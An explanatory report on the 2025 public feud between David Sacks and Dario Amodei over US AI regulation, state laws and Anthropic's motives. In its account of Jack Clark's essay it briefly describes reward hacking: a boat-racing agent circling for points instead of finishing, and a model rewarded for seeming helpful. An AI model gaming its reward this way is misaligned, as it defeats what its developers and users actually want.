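# Dario Amodei's Reply to David Sacks on Anthropic's AI Policy

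## Who are Amodei and Sacks, and what were they fighting over?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then an adviser to President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence (AI), clashed publicly with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, over how the United States should regulate AI. On 14 October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Regulatory capture means that a firm or industry bends the rules that govern it to serve its own interest rather than the public's. On 21 October, Amodei published a statement on Anthropic's website rejecting "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions.

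The two men had been on opposite sides for months by then. In the first half of 2025, Congress debated whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Sacks supported the proposal, Amodei campaigned against it, and Sacks's side lost.

### Amodei and Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a series of AI models that it sells mainly to businesses. Claude counts as a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. In his October statement, Amodei gave that purpose as ensuring "that AI benefits everyone", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*.

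Amodei came to AI from the natural sciences. He began his graduate work at Princeton in theoretical physics and switched to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006, according to a profile in Big Technology (2025). The illness killed half its patients at the time, but within four years a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases. Amodei brings this up when critics call him a "doomer", Silicon Valley's word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster and wants to slow it down. He says the label makes him angry because he knows the harm that slow scientific progress can do.

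Amodei worked at the Chinese search company Baidu and then at Google before joining OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, in 2016. There he led the GPT-3 project, which used more than half of the company's computing power. The role did not give him a say over when OpenAI released its models or how it presented itself publicly, and he and some of his colleagues came to distrust the people who made those decisions. They left in December 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. The group included his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, who became Anthropic's head of policy. An essay Clark published on 13 October 2025 provoked Sacks's post the next day.

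### Sacks and his changes of office

Sacks belongs to an earlier generation of Silicon Valley. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal in its early days, then founded the business-messaging firm Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups. Many more people know him from *All-In*, the weekly podcast on technology and politics that he hosts with three other investors. In 2024 he held a $12 million fund-raiser for Trump at his San Francisco house.

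Trump named him White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency that December. "Czar" is an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across departments. Formally, Sacks was a special government employee, a category for outside experts who may serve up to 130 days a year (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024). The arrangement let him keep working at Craft, which he had made a condition of accepting, and he drew no government salary. He helped draft the AI Action Plan that Trump unveiled in July 2025.

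People also disputed whether Sacks had kept to the 130-day limit. In September 2025, members of Congress noted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) that the administration had reached its 167th business day. If Sacks had worked every business day, he would have reached his limit on 25 July. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay within the limit. The White House counted only the days he worked as czar, but nobody published the total.

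Sacks gave up the post on 26 March 2026, saying that his days had run out, Bose reported for Reuters. A few weeks earlier he had called for the United States to get out of its war with Iran. Some coverage mentioned the two events together, but no evidence has emerged that one led to the other. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of executives and academics that advises the president. The move looks less abrupt because an Associated Press caption, reprinted in Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026), already gave his title as chairman of that council in January.

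Sacks kept his influence. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. That spring, the White House had considered a 90-day government review of new frontier models before release, but Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that 90 days was far too long. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the title of AI czar in October 2026.

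### What each man stood to gain

Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the official who appointed them grants a waiver. Sacks received two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI, in which the White House described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his service. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto positions and were selling stakes in large AI companies, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI.

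Six weeks after the exchange with Amodei, The New York Times reported in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver listed only 11 of those as AI interests. It classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services and 41 of them had "AI" in their names.

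The figure of 449 companies may overstate Sacks's financial interest in AI, because by 2025 a great many software start-ups advertised some use of it, and the count does not show how much money he had in each company. Part of the complaint is that his public filings do not give the size of the remaining stakes or the dates on which he sold the others, so an outsider cannot work out whether the job made him richer or poorer. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

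Sacks rejected all of this. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising positions and that public service had cost him a lot of money. He hired defamation lawyers, who wrote to the newspaper that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics found necessary, and he dismissed the finished article as a "nothing burger", according to The Block's *David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025). The Times stood by its reporting. Sacks has a fair defence on the narrow legal point, since he followed the process the law sets out. But that defence doesn't support his further claim that the ethics office had found no conflicts among his firm's investments, because an official needs a waiver only where a financial interest would otherwise keep him out of a decision. The White House grants the waiver when it judges that the interest is too small to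 matter.

Amodei's financial interest is simpler to describe, and it is much larger now than it was at the time of the quarrel. In mid-2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, and its annualized revenue had tripled in four months to nearly $4.5 billion. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, each of its seven co-founders held stock worth about $14 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, and they had promised to give most of it away. The filing also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced nearly all of it to an accounting rule that made the company revalue notes that convert into shares after its share price rose. He counted $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder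 control, Trump risk, giant losses*, cited the filing's figure of $417 billion for Anthropic's commitments to future leases on computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large has a strong interest in what regulation will cost it and its competitors.

Both men had a financial stake in AI policy, but in different parts of the industry. Sacks had been selling his holdings in the giants and had kept hundreds of smaller companies, such as the coding start-up Replit. These are roughly the "startup ecosystem" that he accused Anthropic of damaging. Such companies also buy Anthropic's models, so the two men's interests are not entirely opposed. Amodei speaks openly for his own firm, as any executive may, but Sacks held public office and had a duty to the public to keep his investments from influencing his judgment.

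### Who makes AI law in the United States

Congress has passed no general statute on AI. Federal agencies apply older laws on fraud, discrimination or product safety where they fit. A president can direct those agencies by executive order but cannot use one to strike down a state law. Most new rules have therefore come from state legislatures. In July 2025, states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Most state AI laws deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) or require companies to disclose information about how their systems work.

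Congress could change this at any time through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It has this power because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can replace the state rules with a national standard, or it can forbid them without replacing them, which leaves the subject largely unregulated until Congress passes a law on it.

People who want a single national rule point out that a developer releases one model to the whole country. If fifty legislatures each set conditions, the developer must satisfy all of them, and in practice the strictest large state decides for everybody else. A big company can hire lawyers to handle this, but a small one may not be able to. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm lobbied for preemption alongside OpenAI and Google, called a patchwork of state laws "a startup killer". The same lobby argued that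 the patchwork would give China an advantage.

The main argument for letting states regulate AI is that Congress has not acted. Deepfakes and automated scam calls were already doing harm, and state legislatures had responded. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this argument in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, adding that she too wanted a federal framework. Some of Trump's supporters agreed that having no rules was dangerous. His former strategist Steve Bannon complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill took ten times more regulation than AI faced.

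Sacks has called for "a single federal or national framework", and Anthropic says it also prefers a national standard. They disagreed about what states should do until Congress passes one. Anthropic argued that states should act in the meantime because the technology moves faster than Congress, while Sacks wanted to block state regulation even before a national standard was in place.

### The moratorium

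That disagreement was tested in the spring of 2025, when the House of Representatives passed Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending measures that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium contained no federal standard to replace the laws it would have frozen.

The Senate could pass the package by simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million in funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state that enforced its own AI laws would risk losing its share. Duffy wrote in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that the effect would have been much the same as an outright ban, because states could not in practice have enforced many existing and proposed laws, including those on sexually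 explicit and political deepfakes. The condition could have halted enforcement of Tennessee's rules on AI in schools, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the measure. It was also the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Amodei opposed the moratorium in a June 2025 New York Times article, calling it "too blunt" and urging the White House to abandon it. It was unusual for the head of a leading AI company to argue publicly for leaving state regulators alone, and it put him in direct opposition to the president's AI adviser four months before their exchange in October.

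State legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. Several Republican senators wanted to keep their states' AI laws, and others disliked the threat to internet grants. One of these Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a softer version. It would have lasted five years and spared laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image and likeness, Andrews reported. Then, during an all-night voting session, Blackburn backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision.

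The amendment passed early on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it and that Cruz himself voted for it. That makes the margin a poor measure of opinion in the Senate. A compromise had been within reach that weekend, and once it collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting against the amendment.

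The states stayed free to legislate. In September California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier models that Anthropic had endorsed, and Sacks attacked the company two weeks later. He also kept pursuing preemption. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered "onerous". Alabama Public Radio's *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position* (2025) describes Sacks as the order's architect. The department would have to win those cases in court, one state at a time, because only Congress could do what the moratorium was meant to do.

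## What did Sacks accuse Anthropic of, and where did the accusation come from?

Sacks began attacking Anthropic during the fight over the moratorium. His post of 14 October 2025 summarized in two sentences an argument that he and his podcast co-hosts had already made at length.

### The attacks of mid-2025

While the moratorium was before Congress, Sacks and the other hosts of *All-In* spent much of one episode on Anthropic and the people they linked to it. The most detailed account is *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, by Mowshowitz, an opponent who writes a newsletter on AI and fears that the technology could kill everyone. He worked from a transcript that rarely showed who was speaking, so he attributed the remarks to the hosts as a group.

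Amodei had recently warned that AI might soon eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs. The hosts called this hype and suggested that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. They also tied the company to effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good. Some of its members give priority to preventing human extinction. The hosts said wealthy effective altruists and former Biden officials had been working towards "global AI governance", in which two or three companies would control the computing power and the government would make their models "woke". In the same episode, the hosts agreed that AI might threaten human existence and praised Claude.

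Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium probably prompted the accusation. Shortly before, the news site Semafor had reported that Anthropic was lobbying against the measure and that this had angered people around Trump. They also resented Anthropic's hiring of Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI. Semafor noted that Anthropic also employed policy staff with Republican ties.

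Mowshowitz objected to the fundraising claim, saying that Anthropic had closed its latest round before Amodei gave his warning. But the company raises money so often that almost anything Amodei says will fall near a funding round, so the timing is weak evidence for either side.

By July the hostility had attracted outside attention. *The dark horse of AI labs*, a Schumpeter business column in The Economist, opened by remarking on how prominent Anthropic's critics had become. The Straits Times reprinted it on 25 July 2025, though some online copies carry later dates. One critic was Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also opposed Amodei over chip sales to China. After Amodei's warning about jobs, Huang said, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says." Another was Sacks, on whose podcast Anthropic had been accused of belonging to a "doomer industrial complex". In an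 interview with the magazine on the eve of the AI Action Plan's release, Amodei showed little patience for the criticism, regretted that politics had turned against safety, and argued that Anthropic's example pushes other companies to take more care.

Most of the column was about how well Anthropic was doing. Businesses supplied 80% of its revenue. Early on, the company had chosen to focus on tools for work instead of entertainment products, which it thought might be addictive. Corporate customers wanted reliable models and respected research into why models go wrong, so the safety mission helped sales. Amodei called the mission and the business "synergistic". Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large investor in Anthropic, expected the focus on safety to help the business even more once models somewhere went badly wrong.

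Anthropic's need for capital was harder to reconcile with its mission. The company was spending cash quickly to train its models, and on 21 July Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff, with evident discomfort, that Anthropic would seek investors in the Gulf. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever profit from our success". He told The Economist that he still worried about the security of American data centres in the Gulf but had become more relaxed about investment from the region.

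The column gives some support to Sacks's suspicion, because customers' worries about AI help a company that sells safety. But Anthropic can profit from those worries without any new law, as when a bank chooses Claude because it fears an unreliable model. For the charge of regulatory capture to hold, Anthropic would also have to be seeking rules for its own advantage, such as rules that cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

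### Clark's essay

On Monday 13 October 2025, Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter, Import AI. It was the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. The talk starts with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argues, people turn on the light and find real creatures. Journalists most often quoted his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

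Clark had watched for a decade as developers added computing power and models gained abilities that few had expected, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He says developers grow these systems more than they design them, and find out what a system can do by testing it afterwards. His newest example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Its system card, the document in which a developer publishes test results, recorded a jump in "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes behaved as though it knew what it was. Clark worries that something complex is happening inside models that nobody can fully explain or predict, and he says his argument does not depend on whether they are conscious.

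To show how a system can pursue the wrong goal, Clark cited an experiment that he and Amodei described at OpenAI in 2016. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled indefinitely to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark thought a language model rewarded for seeming helpful had the same problem, because the reward only approximated what its developers wanted. He also noted that AI was already writing parts of the code used to build its successors. He did not claim that AI could improve itself yet, but he could not rule out that a later system would have its own ideas about how its successor should turn out. He described himself as an optimist about the technology who was also "deeply afraid".

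His policy proposals are mild by comparison. He wants people in the industry to spend less time pressing their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also invites the public to force companies like his to disclose economic data for people anxious about jobs, monitoring data for those worried about children and mental health, and details of misaligned behaviour (models acting against their developers' intentions). The essay names no bill and does not propose to restrict who may build AI.

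Clark writes that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis will surely come. He is arguing that companies should disclose information early so that policymakers have something to go on when the crisis arrives. His reply to Sacks supports this reading, because in it he warned against the kind of restrictive overreaction he thinks held back nuclear power. Still, the passage could alarm a reader who already distrusted Anthropic, since out of context it resembles a description of the strategy Sacks alleged.

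### From Sacks's post to Hoffman's defence

Sacks quoted Clark's post on X the next day, Tuesday 14 October. Besides the line about regulatory capture, he wrote that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that afternoon. He did not address Clark's reasons for being afraid, and Clark had written nothing about startups or state laws. Sacks was using the essay to restate a grievance about SB 53 and the moratorium.

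Clark answered on X in a friendly tone, in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #138 Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that its coding models were helping thousands of new entrepreneurs. He said working with startups had persuaded the company that simple rules would benefit everyone if a threshold protected small firms. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because the law was light and would produce evidence for later federal rules, and he offered to work with Sacks's team. He did not address the claim that Anthropic was behind the state laws in general.

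He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He repeated that the company preferred a federal standard. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, arguing that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

On 15 October Bloomberg ran an opinion column by Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, whose headline framed the dispute as retaliation. Lee wrote that Sacks's post had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The approval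 is fair evidence that the government was not shutting Anthropic out at that point, but it has no bearing on whether Sacks himself was singling the company out. In the same reply, he widened his accusation, writing that Anthropic's strategy towards government and the press had been "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, 2025, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*).

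Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and an author of the AI Action Plan, joined in that week by sharing one of Sacks's posts. Krishnan complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that had traditionally allied itself with the left and resented losing influence. He accused safety groups of using their strength in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". But he also asked them questions that a fair-minded opponent could answer. He asked how many of their employees think the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 10%, and how often safety researchers talk to people who use AI at home or at work. He also asked why a few like-minded donors, such as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fund most of the people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

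Krishnan's post got a better reception than Sacks's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who was annoyed by Sacks's post, conceded that parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom. He also granted that forecasting had not always drawn on a wide enough range of experts. Mowshowitz disagreed with much of what Krishnan wrote but cited it as an example of a better way to argue.

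On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major donor to the Democratic Party, defended Anthropic on X as "one of the good guys". He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, said the firm had invested in Anthropic.

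Sacks focused on Hoffman's politics, calling him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and saying his endorsement was all anyone needed to know. Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, replied "Indeed." 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that, in the same exchange, Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. Amodei published his statement the following day.

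### The accusation, claim by claim

Taken together, Sacks's posts and his podcast remarks make five claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. It does so to obtain regulation that serves its own interest.
3. It is principally responsible for the wave of state AI laws.
4. Those laws damage startups.
5. It is a partisan opponent of the Trump administration, and its product is politically biased.

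Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Anthropic might sincerely believe in the dangers and still benefit from the rules it supports. The state laws might harm startups even if Anthropic had little to do with them. Sacks gave most of his reasons in interviews and on his podcast, where he made a stronger case than in his two sentences on X.

Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers, given what AI had done by late 2025. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarised his view as a "goldilocks" situation: AI had neither destroyed humanity nor replaced most workers, models were improving gradually, and several companies were competing to sell them. If that is right, a senior executive who compares these products to creatures stirring in the dark is frightening people without good reason. Clark's side answers that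 it is too early to judge, because progress could stop being gradual if a system learns to improve itself. The two sides disagree largely about whether the past few years are a good guide to the next few.

Krishnan compared AI to search engines and microchips. He argued that if someone in 1997 had studied whether Google's method of ranking web pages could help people make biological weapons, and forecasters in the 1980s had treated the steady improvement of microchips as a path to doom, they might have stopped both technologies and handed them to America's adversaries. Mowshowitz replied that almost nobody raised such alarms about search engines or microchips, whereas many people have raised them about AI, some long before it worked.

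In November 2025 Sacks argued that money from a few donors helps explain why so many people are worried about AI, a claim examined in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that warn about AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She estimates that these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. Sacks called this "propaganda money" and blamed it for a gap in polls, where 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

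The funding is real, but the poll doesn't show that it caused the difference in opinion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, their politics and much else that could shape opinion of a new technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Little of the argument is specific to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has funded safety research at AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but Sacks did not accuse OpenAI of running the same strategy.

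The charge of regulatory capture follows an economic logic familiar from other industries. Large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and they can also afford to help write the rules. Public fear makes legislators more willing to act, and legislators tend to seek advice from the companies that understand the technology. On this view, Anthropic had both the means and the motive to shape regulation in its favor. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* cited Politico's finding that the company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. However, OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025.

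This suspicion extends beyond Sacks's political allies. 404 Media noted that many of the AI industry's harshest critics would agree that talk of danger makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable, and that incumbents then use that talk to shape the rules. It added that the argument would be more convincing from someone other than Sacks or Musk, given their own access to the president.

Sacks was alleging that Anthropic had gone around the White House to friendlier state governments. That weakens Mowshowitz's objection that the accusation was absurd because a company trying to capture its regulator would hardly pick a fight with the White House's AI adviser. Whether Sacks was right depends on what the state laws require and whom they burden. He returned to the theme in November 2025 on a podcast of Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, whose *David Sacks* (2025) advertised the episode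 as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. By August 2026 he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers and register cars, according to the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally" responsible for state AI laws implies that it did more than any other company, campaign group or legislator to bring them about. Gizmodo found little evidence for this in October 2025. The best case for Sacks relies on a looser idea of responsibility. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed, and Amodei had campaigned against the one measure that would have stopped state AI laws all at once. On this view, Anthropic helped keep the way open for hundreds of bills, even if it drafted none of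 them. But helping to defeat a ban on state laws makes someone much less responsible for those laws than getting them passed would, and Sacks's wording suggests the stronger kind of responsibility.

**Harm to startups.** On *All-In* that autumn, Sacks said the "regulatory frenzy" would produce a patchwork of state laws that hurts new companies, and he singled out recent legislation in California and Colorado, MeriTalk reported. An exemption for small firms in one state's law only partly solves this problem, because the next state may leave it out and a founder has to check every law either way. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 only the week before as a good candidate for a national framework. If so, he had no major objection to the law's requirements, and his complaint was about who had passed it and how many other states might add their own rules.

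**Partisanship and bias.** Sacks had more material for the charge of partisanship than for the charge of bias. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Quartz noted that he stayed away from a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, and Anthropic refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) observed that Amodei's absence from White House events left those events to rivals such as OpenAI. These facts show political distance, but not that Anthropic chose its policies to oppose Trump, and its ban on domestic surveillance applied to every customer.

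The charge of bias is harder to interpret because "backdoor Woke AI" can mean two things. 404 Media understood Sacks to mean that Anthropic makes a "woke" product, which researchers can check by asking Claude political questions and comparing its answers with those of other models. But on his podcast, Sacks had said that state laws might push diversity, equity and inclusion requirements onto developers. That claim concerns the laws' effect on every company's models, so showing that Claude is politically neutral would not refute it.

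## What did Amodei's statement say, and what did it leave unanswered?

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied to Sacks's two sentences in about 1,100 words. After a short introduction, he made nine points under three headings. The first four points covered Anthropic's alignment with the Trump administration, and the other five covered its preference for a national AI standard and its progress on political bias in its models.

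Amodei introduced the "inaccurate claims" with phrases such as "Some have suggested" and "I've heard arguments", without naming who had made them. The first column of the table is therefore based on what Sacks and his allies had been saying.

| Claim against Anthropic | Amodei's reply | Support he offered |
|---|---|---|
| It acts as a foe of the administration | It works for federal agencies, praised the AI Action Plan and sent executives to White House events | Checkable facts, plus his own account of a "good conversation" with Trump |
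| It hires Biden's officials | It hires from both parties, as its rivals do, and former Trump officials sit on its advisory council | A checkable fact, though without names, and an assurance that politics plays no part |
| It fought the moratorium | Many others did too, and the Senate rejected the measure 99–1 | Checkable facts |
| It drives state regulation | Congress is too slow, so Anthropic backed one California law that exempts smaller companies | Checkable facts about the law, and an argument that AI is moving too fast to wait |
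| It harms startups | Startups are among its most important customers | An argument from interest, with the company's own customer numbers |
| State laws help China | Selling advanced chips to China would help it more | A comparison without figures, and a checkable fact about Anthropic's sales policy |
| Its models are politically biased | Most rivals' models are no better | Two outside studies and the company's own tests |

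### The appeal to Vance

In the first paragraph of his statement, Amodei agreed with Vice President JD Vance that people should make the most of helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, and limit the harmful ones. In the last paragraph, he quoted Vance and wrote that the remark "perfectly captures our view".

Vance had made the remark on the conservative channel Newsmax on 16 October, two days after Sacks's post. He said AI was "still in many cases very dumb" and would probably both help and hurt Americans, according to The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Slams ChatGPT’s ‘Weird Porn’ Venture*. His example of a bad use was OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for verified adults. He also worried about surveillance, fraud and harm to children online, but was less concerned about AI taking jobs.

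Amodei endorsed Vance's remark that AI should do more good than harm, which committed him to very little because almost anyone could agree with it. Vance did not include the systems with goals of their own that Clark had written about in his list of harms, and he played down the job losses that Amodei had predicted. Amodei also did not mention that Vance had been criticising one of Anthropic's main rivals.

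Eight months earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vance had sounded much more like Sacks. He said that the people who most aggressively demand regulation very often already have a market advantage. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether those rules would serve the public or the incumbent, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, though he allowed that some safety concerns were legitimate. Other parts of the speech suited Amodei better, including a promise to protect American chip technology and keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. Amodei could have answered the vice president's question about incumbents, but he quoted the friendlier interview instead.

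### Agreement with the administration

Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic was not hostile to the government was its work for federal agencies. In July 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Anthropic was also offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. Claude ran on classified networks through partners such as the data-analysis company Palantir, and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. These arrangements show that agencies wanted the product and Anthropic was willing to supply it, but they are weaker evidence that the company agreed with the White House about regulation, the subject of the dispute.

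In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic applauded faster permits for data centres and energy projects and noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own earlier advice. It also wrote that strict export controls and transparency standards "remain crucial next steps", implying that the plan did not go far enough. Amodei mentioned the praise but not the reservation, although he argued for both policies later in his statement.

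Amodei did not dispute that Anthropic had hired people from the Biden administration. He replied that every major AI company hires from both parties. In March 2026, the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) was still repeating Sacks's point that officials behind Biden's AI policy had gone to work for Anthropic.

Amodei also put his opposition to the moratorium under the heading about alignment. The moratorium was in the bill that the House had passed, and an amendment later removed it, but Amodei described the moratorium itself as "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's bill. His wording made a months-long fight with the president's AI adviser look like a minor disagreement over one clause.

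### The national standard and SB 53

Amodei repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard, wrote that he had proposed one months earlier, and presented SB 53 as a stopgap until Congress acted. He wrote that the law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with gross annual revenue below $500 million. He did not mention its rules on reporting serious incidents, or the whistleblower protections that The Decoder had listed in its report on Sacks's accusation.

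The revenue threshold was nevertheless his most concrete answer on startups, since anyone can read it in the law. He added that Anthropic had supported the exemption and "proposed an early version of it", but he cited no document. Nextgov wrongly called the revenue threshold a profit threshold, which would be a very different rule, because an AI company can take in billions of dollars and still make a loss. 404 Media understood Amodei to mean that Anthropic had withheld its support until the bill contained the exemption, but he did not write that.

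Sacks had blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of regulation in many states. Amodei defended one state law but did not say whether Anthropic was responsible for the others.

### Startups as customers

Sacks's charge about startups concerned the effects of state laws. Amodei answered a slightly different charge, about motives, when he denied that Anthropic was "somehow interested in harming" startups. A company can hurt startups without wanting to, for example by backing a rule that costs them more than the company expected.

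Amodei argued that harming startups would go against Anthropic's own interests. He said the company worked with tens of thousands of them and partnered with hundreds of venture capital firms and accelerators, which are programmes that fund and train new companies, and added, "Damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us." This reasoning is sound for companies that build on Claude. If a startup sells legal software and pays Anthropic whenever its product uses the model, Anthropic loses that revenue when the startup fails.

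The reasoning fails for a startup that wants to train and sell a model that competes with Claude. Anthropic earns little from such a company and may lose customers to it. A law that made training more expensive could keep this rival out of the market without harming the legal-software firm, which would keep buying from Anthropic and have fewer other suppliers to choose from. Anthropic could therefore want thousands of startups to thrive and still profit from rules that held back a few of them.

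Anthropic's contracts treat the two sorts of company differently. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. Staff at Musk's xAI lost access to Claude through Cursor, a coding tool, under this policy. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reported that an xAI co-founder told colleagues that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing the policy against all its major competitors. The clause shows that Anthropic's goodwill towards startups ends when they begin to compete with it, though a company is entitled to refuse to help its rivals, and a private contract is not regulation.

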